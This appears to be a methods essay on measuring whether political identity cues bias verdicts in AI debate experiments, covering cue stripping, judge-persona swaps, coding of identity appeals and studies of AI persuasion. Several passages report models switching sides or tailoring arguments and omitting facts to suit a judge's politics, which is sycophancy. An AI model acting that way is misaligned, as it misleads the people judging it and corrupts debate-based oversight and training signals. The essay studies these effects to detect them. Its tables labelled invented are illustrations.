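The gap is 14 points narrower in the stripped version than in the placebo version, which is the right comparison. It is 16 points narrower than in the original, but 2 of those points come from rewriting alone. By the earlier formula, detecting a 14-point change takes about 380 verdicts in each of the six cells, or about 2,300 in total.

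The remaining 24-point gap could come from prior beliefs and values. It could also come from political identity, because editing cannot hide which side is defending a handgun ban.

The test is more useful when a policy doesn't reveal which party supports it. Research described on a London School of Economics blog (2019) found that party cues had less influence on people's views of a policy when its ideological direction was obvious than when it was ambiguous. A debate about the ordinance could include a more ambiguous question, such as whether the city should pay for gun lockers at the entrances to public buildings. Gun owners might welcome the convenience and supporters of the ban might welcome the safety, so a reader who sees no party labels would have trouble guessing which party is in favour.

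Researchers can swap cues instead of removing them, for example by crediting the study of 40 cities to a conservative think tank. Swapping produces a larger contrast, so the test needs fewer judges. The stripped version is still worth including, because it shows whether judges are drawn to their own side's label or put off by the other side's. But an odd pairing, such as a conservative think tank whose research supports a handgun ban, may make judges suspicious or catch their attention.

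### What party labels do to opinions

The classic evidence that labels matter comes from Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*. Students with strong party loyalties read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, housing subsidies and college tuition. The harsh plan paid $250 a month for at most 18 months. In one experiment, each liberal student read about one of the plans. In another, conservative students read about both, in slightly less extreme forms. Some students saw no party labels, while others learned that Republicans backed the generous plan or that Democrats backed the harsh one. They rated their support from 1 to 7:

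| Students | Party labels | Generous plan | Harsh plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | None | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals | Shown | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives | None | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives | Shown | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Each group preferred the plan that suited its ideology when the plans had no party labels, but switched to the plan its party backed when labels were added. The conservatives who saw labels remembered about as many details as those who did not, and they reported reading just as carefully, so the labels did not simply make them skim. Students also rated their party's position as a minor influence on their opinion, so asking judges whether a label swayed them can't replace removing the label.

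These experiments were small, with 54 liberals and 31 conservatives, all students Cohen chose for their strong views. The report that liberals read also quoted politicians from both parties, so the labels were not the only difference between versions. When Cohen removed the quotations in a further experiment, liberals' support for the generous plan averaged 5.20 without labels and 4.07 when they read that Democrats opposed it, a smaller but still clear effect.

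The students read a policy description with little or no argument, but a debate judge reads long arguments on both sides, and the labels might make the judge ignore one side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this possibility, as Halber describes in *Study*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. In September 2021, the researchers asked about 24 policy issues in a survey of more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Before giving an opinion, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters learned that Trump supported waterboarding terrorism suspects, and some read that the CIA had concluded such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence.

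Both the leader's position and the opposing message influenced opinions. The message moved people by a similar amount whether or not they knew their leader disagreed with it, so there was no meaningful interaction between the cue and the message. Brailey and Kelly reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, and the results held up under several additional checks.

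This seems to conflict with Cohen's results, in which labels overwhelmed the content of the plans. Cohen's students may have relied on the label because they had to work out what the details of a plan implied, whereas an explicit argument leaves less room for interpretation. The later study is also a better guide to how people respond to arguments because it had a much larger sample and covered a wider range of issues, though its messages were single paragraphs with no opposing debater.

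Researchers can look for the same pattern in AI debates by varying both the cues and the strength of the evidence. Suppose replacing a weak study with a strong one in the stripped transcript raises Republicans' support for the ordinance by 10 points. If the replacement has the same effect with the cues present, the cues shift verdicts without reducing the effect of the evidence. If it raises support by only 2 points, the cues are making Republicans discount the stronger evidence. The second result would be more worrying for AI debate, because better evidence would do little to help the side that has it.

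Debates may weaken political cues simply by informing people. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, ran two large experiments to find out why party cues matter much more in some settings than in others. Giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. In the LSE post's example, Democrats would support whichever tax their party favored, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes take a larger share of poor people's income.

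The finding suggests that, in a debate, making sure the debaters explain what the ordinance would do may reduce the effect of labels more than telling judges to concentrate. This is hard to reconcile with the energy law experiment described earlier, in which people who expected to justify their views stopped following endorsements. Expecting to explain yourself may change your goals as well as how hard you think. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary of Tappin and McKay's research, adds that the effect varied by issue and that some people may use policy details as further signals of what their group would want. A Republican who learns that the ordinance exempts licensed hunters might think it a good compromise, or might only infer that other Republicans would accept it.

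### Rewriting one side of an AI debate

Liu and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this test in AI debate, although they changed rhetoric instead of political cues. They began with an ordinary debate about each of four detective stories, then had an AI model rewrite only one side's arguments and rebuttals, leaving the opening statements and the other side's turns unchanged. One plan fixed the facts and claims in each turn, and another set the style. The model wrote each rebuttal to answer the opponent's planned claim rather than its exact words, so the replies still made sense when the wording changed.

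Researchers could use a fixed plan to generate versions of a debate with and without political cues from the same set of claims. This would suit cue removal well because editing a finished transcript can make it inconsistent. If one AI system mentions a progressive think tank and the other replies by mocking progressives, an editor who changes only the first passage leaves a reply to something that is no longer there.

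The rewritten side used one of four techniques: returning repeatedly to an early fact, adding length, committing logical fallacies or using needless jargon. The average shift toward that side was 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 judges saw each technique. This is reasonably good evidence that the techniques worked as a group, but weak evidence about which ones worked.

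Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' regression to political cues:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βX

Here p is the probability that a judge picks Side A. In the detective study, X was 1 if Side A used the technique, −1 if Side B used it and 0 if neither did. For political cues, X could be 1 if the cues link Side A to the judge's party and Side B to the other, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if the transcript has no cues. A positive β would mean that the cues move verdicts toward the side linked to the judge's party. If the sides are otherwise evenly matched, so that α is 0, a β of 0.35 means that judges pick Side A 58.7% of the time when it is linked to their party and 41.3% when Side B is. Each rate is 8.7 points from the 50% expected without cues, about the size of the shift in the detective study.

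There is no particular reason to expect political cues to have an effect of that size. Liu and colleagues did not measure anyone's political identity, and their participants lived in 35 countries. The shift may also be larger than it would be with ordinary transcripts, because every rewritten debate had already swayed at least one AI judge. But judges have no group to defend in a detective story, so political labels could easily have a larger effect than jargon.

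Judges in the study were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An order effect that large could hide the effect of a few labels. Researchers should therefore use the same speaking order in the original, placebo and stripped versions of a debate, and reverse it in all three for half of the judges.

### When a cue is evidence

The main objection to removing cues is that they can help judges assess how reliable a source is. A judge who changes a verdict after learning who paid for a study may be reasoning well.

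*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate reflection from political identity. In its experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with ChatGPT over three rounds. ChatGPT was instructed to persuade them of the view most economists hold, without inventing evidence. Before the discussion, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. A stronger version of this warning also described political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with a politician from that party.

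Without a warning, people's agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strong warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party, had no detectable effect. The reduction did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

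Since only the partisan warnings worked, people were reacting to the direction of the alleged bias and not just to the idea that a chatbot can be wrong. That could still be sensible, because a bias against your own party is a reason to discount a chatbot's political arguments, and it is harder to correct for a bias when you don't know its direction. The strong warning also led people to argue back more, which changed their conversations. Judges who read a finished debate would all see the same text, so the effect of a warning would be easier to interpret. They would also see an opponent's reply, while ChatGPT was the only adviser in this experiment, as in consultancy.

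Bayes' rule shows why removing a source's name can make a verdict worse. Suppose a neutral research group has a 60% chance of reporting that handgun bans work if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't, for a likelihood ratio of 3. For a think tank committed to gun control, the chances are 90% and 60%, for a ratio of 1.5. A judge who starts at even odds should be 75% confident that bans work after a favourable report from the neutral group, but only 60% confident after one from the think tank. If the stripped transcript credits the think tank's study to "a research group", a judge may assume that the group is neutral and become too confident that bans work.

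People seem to treat cues partly as information. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found in three survey experiments that people followed their party much less when they learned that it had adopted its position because of lobbying by interest groups and donors. If people followed their party purely out of loyalty, its reasons would not matter to them. An endorsement that goes against a party's usual leanings is also better evidence than one that fits them. In Cohen's first experiment, students of both ideologies rated a plan more favourably when it came from the party they would have expected to oppose it, which hints that they too used the cue as information.

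However, trust can itself be partisan. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, an experiment on attitudes to reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, people rated their trust in a messenger from 0 to 10. Republicans trusted a Republican messenger about 1.0 point more than a Democratic one, and Democrats favoured their own messengers by about 1.3 points. Support for the technology rose by only about 0.4 points in each party. Democratic and Republican messengers can't both be the more reliable source on a factual question, so at least one party was trusting the wrong people or trusting them too much. Party loyalty may likewise lead a judge to believe sincerely that a label is evidence.

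Researchers can reduce the problem by removing cues in stages. In one version of the transcript, they would remove only the slogans, the mayors' party and the phrase "gun lobby", which have almost no bearing on whether the study of 40 cities is sound. In another, they would also remove the description of the think tank. A change in verdicts after the first edit is hard to defend as a response to evidence, but a change that appears only after the second might be reasonable.

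Researchers could tell judges how reliable the source is, so that they don't have to infer it from the label. Every transcript might state that independent teams had checked ten of the think tank's earlier studies and confirmed eight, and half of the transcripts would also call the think tank progressive. The label might still carry a little information, for instance about which studies the think tank chooses to publish. But if the word "progressive" made Democrats much more likely to accept the study and Republicans much less likely, concern about the source's reliability would be a less convincing explanation than if the judges hadn't known its record.

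## Changing the judge's stated identity to see whether debaters adapt

Removing identity cues shows how judges respond to them, but not why the debaters used them. An AI system might write "the gun lobby" for any reader, or only when its instructions describe the judge as a Democrat. To find out, researchers can copy the résumé experiment described earlier, which economists call an audit study. They keep the question, the assigned side and the available evidence the same, change only the judge's stated identity, and compare the arguments. The test costs little to run because it doesn't require any verdicts.

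### Running a persona swap

Suppose an AI system defends the handgun ordinance using a file of ten facts. In half of the runs, researchers state in its instructions that the judge is a 45-year-old Democrat from the suburbs. In the other half, they change only the party, to Republican. AI models rarely write the same text twice, so researchers need many arguments for each persona. They can then check whether arguments written for different personas differ more than arguments written for the same one.

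One way to measure this is with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar lists, so researchers can calculate a distance between any two arguments. In this invented result, the system wrote 50 arguments for each persona:

| Pair of arguments | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Both for a Democratic judge | 0.21 |
| Both for a Republican judge | 0.19 |
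| One for each | 0.26 |

Arguments for the same persona are 0.20 apart on average, which is the baseline, and arguments for different personas are 0.26 apart. Researchers use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the extra 0.06. They shuffle the persona labels among the 100 arguments, recalculate the extra distance, and repeat this 10,000 times. If only 30 of the shuffles give 0.06 or more, the p-value is about 0.003.

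The test needs enough arguments per persona to be able to produce a low p-value. With three per persona, there are only ten ways to divide the six arguments into two equal groups, so the p-value can't fall below 0.10. With four per persona, there are 35 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

Researchers could instead train a classifier to guess the persona from the argument. If it is right about 68 of 100 new arguments, compared with about 50 by guessing, the persona has affected the text. A classifier can detect a difference in a few words that hardly changes the average distance. Researchers should test it on questions that were not in its training data, because it may have learned only how the system writes about this ordinance.

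As a placebo, researchers can swap an irrelevant detail, such as whether the judge was born in March or October. Opening statements are the simplest place to start, because in later rounds the debaters answer each other, so a change in one side's arguments also changes the other's. Researchers can prevent this by giving the system the same opposing turns in every run.

### Side, evidence and appeals to the group

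An extra distance of 0.06 doesn't show what changed. If the format lets a debater choose its side, it may choose the one that the judge already favours. A debater with an assigned side may select different facts from the file. It may also appeal to the judge's group, for instance by telling a Republican that conservatives have always stood with the police. These changes need separate counts. In the invented example, where the system always defends the ordinance, the 50 arguments for each persona might divide as follows:

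| Arguments that | Democratic judge | Republican judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cite the study of 40 cities | 44 | 41 |
| Cite police chiefs who support the ban | 12 | 31 |
| Appeal to the judge's political group | 3 | 17 |

Chance could easily explain the difference in the first row, but the differences in the other two rows are too large for that. To count the appeals, researchers would need a coding scheme and coders who don't know which persona the system was given.

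Choosing different evidence for different judges can be reasonable. A Republican judge may doubt that police could enforce the ban, and the police chiefs' support partly answers that doubt. But leaving out an important weakness in a study only when the judge is unlikely to look for it is a problem. Appeals to the judge's political group are harder to defend, because they have no bearing on whether the ban reduces shootings. Changing sides matters most for training. A system that supported the ban before Democrats and opposed it before Republicans could win both debates, and developers would be rewarding it for agreeing with each judge.

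*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers should measure content separately from wording. GPT-4 wrote messages about immigration and schools, some tailored to the reader. Embeddings of the full tailored and generic messages formed distinct clusters, but embeddings of one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. Tailoring had changed the presentation much more than the central argument. The summaries left out most of the supporting facts, though, so the messages could still have used different evidence.

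### Models that change sides

In their 2025 debates on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues let models choose which side to defend. They first asked four models 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who is having a hard time. They repeated and reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which every model's answers stayed consistent. They then wrote judge personas likely to disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution faced a vindictive judge inclined toward vigilante justice.

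The models often abandoned their original answer and chose the side that suited the judge's persona. They rarely changed sides when the judge had no persona, and the difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more often in debate.

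The models were told that the goal was to convince the judge, so they may have just been following instructions. The experiment shows that models can infer what a judge is likely to think and will use that to persuade the judge. It is less informative about political identity, because the personas described values and character rather than party. It also had no personas that agreed with the model, which would have shown whether any description of a judge makes the model's choice of side less stable.

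The experiment can't show whether changing sides wins debates. The AI judge never saw the personas and was instructed to be objective. With that judge, models were more persuasive when they defended their original answers, so changing sides may have made them lose some debates. The judge also chose the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, regardless of who was arguing. Carro and colleagues suggest that this was largely due to the judge's prior beliefs, though one side of many dilemmas may have been easier to defend. Either way, a debater's choices could have only a limited effect on the verdict.

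### Separating a judge's party from the judge's opinions

A debater told that the judge is a Republican knows the judge's group and can guess the judge's opinions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied group and opinion separately to study sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The researchers asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items about US policy. Each prompt included the user's political group (one of nine defined by the Pew Research Center), an opinion from the user, both, or neither. Three AI models scored each reply from −10 (left-leaning) to +10 (right-leaning).

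In the table, each figure is the gap between a model's shift for right-leaning users and its shift for left-leaning ones:

| Model | Group description only | Stated opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

All 13 models moved toward the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The models that responded most to group descriptions tended to respond least to stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinions users stated. An audit that described judges only by their opinions would make Kimi K2.5 look resistant to pressure from the judge, even though it was the model most affected by group membership.

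Sometimes the user's political group affected the replies more than the user's stated opinion did. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning view, the replies from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. The exact size of the shift is uncertain, because the AI models scoring the replies agreed less when a prompt contained both a group and an opinion.

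Tailoring to a group was also harder to notice. The share of replies that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when users stated an opinion, but only to 20% when the prompt described their group. A reader may therefore find a single transcript fairly balanced and notice the tailoring only by comparing it with one written for another persona.

These models were commenting on news for a user, which may invite more tailoring than a debate with an assigned side. The group descriptions also included political profiles, so they conveyed some opinions. To audit the ordinance debate, researchers could describe four judges: a Democrat and a Republican who support handgun bans, and one of each who oppose them. If the system cites the police chiefs mainly to the two judges who oppose bans, it is probably answering an expected objection. If it cites them mainly to the two Republicans,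 it is responding to party even though the descriptions state each judge's position on bans.

### Debaters who knew the persona

In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced their human judges with AI models. GPT-4o played each participant, using a persona that listed details such as age, education, religion and politics, along with the person's beliefs about COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also saw the persona and 77.3% when they didn't.

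That gap is weak evidence that knowing the persona matters. If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as in the human study, the difference is five or six verdicts. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +7 percentage points, so knowing the persona might have helped, hurt or made no difference. Comparing the same claims in both versions could narrow the interval somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

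The prompt for debaters who knew the persona also included instructions, absent from the other prompt, to put evidence in their own words, highlight only brief points and avoid repeating evidence. Any of these could have made the debates easier to judge, so a clean comparison would change only the persona.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. Both debaters saw the persona, so the one defending the truth and the one defending the falsehood could both have tailored their arguments to it, and the effects on accuracy could have cancelled out. The persona could also have helped some judges and misled others. Researchers would need to compare the transcripts to detect tailoring. They could test whether tailoring works by showing the persona to only one debater and measuring how often that side wins.

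Withholding the judge's persona from debaters may not stop them from tailoring their arguments altogether, because the judge's questions can also reveal their politics, as when a judge keeps asking about the right to self-defence. Researchers can test for this by keeping the persona fixed and changing only the judge's questions.

### Whether tailored arguments persuade people more

Tailoring affects verdicts only if it changes people's minds, and most large experiments find that it adds little persuasive effect. The experiment closest to a persona swap is in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024). GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four political issues. Messages tailored to the reader's real characteristics moved opinions by an average of 4.8 percentage points, those tailored to false characteristics by 3.1,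 and untailored ones by 6.2. Tailoring to real characteristics was not significantly more persuasive than tailoring to false ones or not tailoring.

The results varied by issue. On support for NATO, correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 5.6 points, clearly more than the 1.0 for wrongly tailored ones, but even there the generic message did better, at 8.4. Matching the message to the reader may have mattered mainly because a mismatched message was off-putting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree with their two critics that the study doesn't rule out effective personalisation, since it tested one model and one way of prompting it.

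A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. In it, 76,977 people in the UK talked with AI models about political issues. Giving the model information about the person, or training it on such information, added 0.43 percentage points to its persuasive effect (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, while telling it to present the issue in terms of the person's moral values made it less persuasive.

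This suggests that a debater gains more from providing information than from flattering a group, which is moderately good news for AI debate. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a debater that wins by citing many facts still needs an opponent who can check them.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 was given a participant's age, politics and other details, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than after a debate with another person. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with these details than without them. The researchers later found a calculation error, and their *Author Correction* (2026) puts the p-value for that comparison at 0.07.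 The estimated advantage is still large, at 49% higher odds, but the interval runs from −3% to 128%. The participants were defending an assigned side, which may have made them less willing to change their minds than a judge would be.

Some studies find a benefit from personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to the politicians using them. However, these ratings may only show that people prefer messages they already agree with. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that political ads matched to a reader's personality kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned the reader about the targeting. The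 ads were matched to personality rather than party, so group loyalty may not explain the advantage. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting.

Survey experiments can greatly overstate how much chatbots persuade people in daily life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants' views by 0.36. Much of the difference arose because the subject seldom came up, and 40% of those given the stealth chatbot never saw it mentioned.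 A debate judge has to read arguments on the subject, so the larger figure is probably the better guide to debate, although an opponent's replies should reduce the effect.

None of these studies measured how tailoring affects debate verdicts. To do so, researchers could have the same debater write one version for a Democratic judge and another for a Republican judge, then give each version to judges from both parties. Suppose the debater wins 52% of the time when the judge belongs to the party the version was written for and 49% when the judge doesn't. By the earlier formula, detecting that difference takes about 4,400 verdicts in each group. The effect of even a gap that small could accumulate during training, and running this test before and after training would help detect that. If appeals to the judge's group became more common, training may have been rewarding them.

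### How well a persona stands in for a partisan

AI judges with personas could supply thousands of verdicts cheaply, but only if they decide as real partisans would. Rahman and colleagues checked this by giving AI judges the same debates and consultancies that their human participants had judged:

| Procedure | Agreement without a persona | Agreement with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 52.2% | 64.7% |
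| Debate | 67.9% | 66.1% |

Judges who chose at random would agree half the time. The persona noticeably increased agreement in consultancy but not in debate. Among sceptical participants, agreement in debate was 70.4% without the persona and 64.8% with it. If personas captured how people with particular beliefs judge debates, agreement should have risen.

Some of the agreement simply reflects accuracy, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree. The human judges were right about 70% of the time and the AI judges with personas about 77%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 61% of debates:

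0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.23 ≈ 0.61

The observed 66.1% agreement is only 5 points higher than unrelated mistakes would produce. Without personas, the AI judges were right about 70% of the time, so unrelated mistakes would produce 58% agreement, and the observed figure was 10 points higher. This calculation is rough because some claims were harder than others, but it suggests that the personas did not make the AI judges' mistakes more like those of the people they were imitating. A test for bias depends on those mistakes. Even a perfect imitation would not reach 100% agreement, because people don't always give the same verdict twice.

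A persona may also reproduce a partisan's opinions but not how that person responds to arguments. When Fu and colleagues gave five models political personas of their own, the personas changed the models' starting positions but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's identity or opinion then moved the models. A persona judge might start out opposed to the ordinance, as many Republicans would, but weigh the evidence much as the underlying model does. An experiment with such judges could miss an identity effect that real Republicans would show.

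The opposite error is possible too. Hackenburg and Margetts note that models can reduce a varied group to its most common opinion, so Republican personas might disagree with each other less than real Republicans do. Persona judges are useful for trying out an experiment and finding faults in its materials, but researchers still need real partisans to learn whether tailoring changes partisans' verdicts.

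## Coding the transcripts and the judges' stated reasons

Counting appeals to a judge's political group, as in the persona swap, requires a rule for recognising them. Researchers can apply such a rule to debate transcripts and sort judges' stated reasons in much the same way. Both methods take little extra work because most debate experiments already save this text. But transcripts show only what the debaters wrote, and judges often misreport why they reached a verdict.

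### Recognising an identity appeal

An identity appeal is a passage that gives membership in a political group, or the group's approval or disapproval, as a reason to favour one side. "Progressives everywhere support this ban" is an appeal because the only reason given is who supports it. Identity cues are a broader category. "A progressive think tank compared 40 cities" contains a cue but is not an appeal, because the reason given is the comparison.

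A codebook defines each category and gives an example. For the ordinance debate, it might look like this:

| Category | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared membership | The debater speaks as one of the judge's group | As conservatives, we stand with the police, and the police want this ban. |
| Party endorsement | A party or its leaders support one side | Every Democrat on the council supports the ordinance. |
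| Attack on a rival group | A position is wrong because of who holds it | The people fighting this ban are the same Republicans who fight everything. |
| Loyalty test | Group members must agree | No real Republican would vote to disarm a neighbour. |
| No identity appeal | Evidence, values or anything else | Shootings fell by 10% in the cities that passed bans. |

Party endorsements need their own category because they can be evidence, as when a party has a good record on gun laws. Researchers can then run the analysis with and without them. The codebook also needs rules for borderline passages. For example, "the gun lobby has no answer to these figures" insults a group, but its main point is that nobody has rebutted the figures.

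Two coders should apply the codebook separately, without knowing who won or which party the judge belongs to. If they knew, they might search harder for appeals when a weak argument had won. As with marking cues, it helps to have one coder from each party.

### Agreement between coders

If two coders often disagree, the category is too vague to count. The percentage of passages on which they agree is a poor measure of this, because coders who rarely mark anything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. (It is named after a different Cohen from the one who ran the welfare experiments.) The formula is:

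κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders check 200 passages for identity appeals:

| | Coder B: appeal | Coder B: no appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: appeal | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no appeal | 10 | 160 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 passages, or 90%. Each coder marks 15% of the passages as appeals, so by chance they would agree on 74.5%:

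0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745

κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

The lower figure describes their work better, because they agreed on only half of the 40 passages that either of them marked. Many researchers would revise the codebook at this point and try again.

Liu and colleagues had two coders sort the reasons that 242 judges wrote after the detective debates. The coders initially agreed on 80% of responses about the main reason for the verdict, and on 80% about whether the judge had alluded to a bias or a flaw in reasoning. The researchers didn't report kappa, but a rough estimate from their final counts is about 0.74 for the main reason, which had eight categories in fairly wide use. For allusions to bias it is only about 0.2, because around 86% of responses contained none. Identity appeals may be similarly rare, so a high percentage of agreement on them would be weak evidence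 that the coding was reliable.

### Strategies in the COVID-19 debates

Rahman and colleagues coded how their AI debaters and consultants tried to persuade judges. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how heavily each argument relied on each strategy, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extensively). The researchers counted a strategy as present if its average rating was at least moderate.

| Strategy | Debate | Consultancy |
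|---|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts a claim | 67% | 43–56% |
| Encouraging critical thinking | 25–28% | 15–23% |
| Alternative explanations | 23–27% | 25–35% |
| Pointing out inconsistencies or fallacies | 7–8% | 0–3% |
| Discussing harms | 3–5% | 3–10% |

The ranges cover both mainstream and sceptical judges. For consultancy, they also cover advisers arguing for right and wrong answers. Building rapport, encouraging empathy, telling stories and addressing psychological needs were all rare.

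This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the debates were free of identity appeals. The categories came from research on AI conversations with people who believed conspiracy theories, so they describe ways to talk someone out of a belief. The category closest to an identity appeal is "common ground", which covers beliefs or values the speaker and listener share. It would include both "we both want safe streets" and "as conservatives, we stand with the police". No category covers attacks on a rival group or tests of loyalty.

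The experiment also gave the debaters little reason to use such appeals. They received reference sources and instructions to argue from them, they didn't know the human judges' politics, and many of the claims weren't political. Debaters who had to defend a handgun ban to a judge they knew was a Republican might behave quite differently.

The two AI coders' ratings correlated at 0.56 to 0.68, which the researchers call moderate agreement. Correlation is a looser test of agreement than kappa, since it can be high even if one coder always gives higher ratings than the other. Two AI models may also overlook the same appeals. Before relying on AI coders, researchers could compare a few hundred of the AI ratings with ratings by human coders from both parties.

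### Why the raw win rate misleads

Comparing how often debaters win with and without identity appeals can be a misleading test of whether the appeals work, because debaters choose when to use them, and one with a weak case may have few other arguments. In the COVID-19 experiment, consultants arguing for a wrong answer urged judges to think critically somewhat more often (20% to 23%) than those arguing for a right one (15%). A simple comparison of success rates could therefore have made that strategy look less effective than it was.

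Suppose researchers code both sides of 400 debates, and in each debate one side has the stronger case:

| Debater's case | Win rate with identity appeals | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 70% of 100 | 65% of 300 |
| Weaker | 35% of 300 | 30% of 100 |
| All debaters | 44% of 400 | 56% of 400 |

Debaters who use appeals win about 12 percentage points less often overall, but 5 points more often than debaters with equally good cases who don't use them. The overall figure is misleading because most appeals come from debaters who were likely to lose anyway.

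The opposite error is also possible. A more capable AI system might both argue better and use more appeals, and researchers would then attribute the effect of its arguments to the appeals.

To compare cases of equal strength, researchers need a measure of strength that the appeals can't affect. One option is the share of new judges who side with the debater after reading a transcript with the appeals removed. The analysis should also separate judges by party. An appeal to conservatives might win over Republicans and put off Democrats, leaving the average win rate unchanged even though political identity drove many verdicts.

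Even a careful comparison could miss some other difference between the debaters. Researchers can avoid this by generating two versions of each speech from a fixed plan, one with an appeal and one without, and assigning them to judges at random. Coding the transcripts first is still useful because it shows which appeals debaters make, and therefore which ones are worth testing.

### Coding judges' reasons

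Researchers can ask judges to explain their verdicts in a sentence or two, then sort the explanations into three types:

| Type of reason | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Argument-based | The study of 40 cities was much larger than anything the other side had. |
| Value-based | People have a right to defend themselves, even if the ban would save lives. |
| Group-based | I won't side with people who look down on towns like mine. |

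Some reasons fit more than one type. "I don't trust a progressive think tank" could be a judgement about the source's record or a rejection of its politics. Liu and colleagues let coders record a main reason and a secondary one, which would suit such cases.

A judge's stated reason can also look based on the arguments when something else may also have influenced the verdict. In one of Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, a sceptical judge began with the correct belief that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The consultant argued that this was false, and the judge came to agree with complete confidence, explaining, "I agree with AI, otherwise the spread of covid would have been worst". But just before the verdict, the judge had welcomed the consultant's case and added, "i think the spread of covid was over rated". The conclusion suited a view the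 judge seems to have held already, and a coder who read only the final explanation would miss this.

In the detective debates, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But such evidence came up mostly in the two stories that judges found easiest, so the overall figures exaggerate how generally it helps. In one of these stories, judges who cited it were right less often than those who didn't (63% against 76%). In the other, about a stolen necklace, they were right far more often (85% against 25%). Physical evidence may therefore help judges where it is decisive.

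### Why stated reasons can be wrong

Even an honest reason may be mistaken. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the best-known demonstration, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

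People can also get cause and effect backwards when explaining their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, although these were essentially the same in both. They said these features had made them like him less, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated the features. A partisan judge could similarly reject a debater's side for political reasons, find its evidence weak as a result, and sincerely report that the weak evidence decided the verdict.

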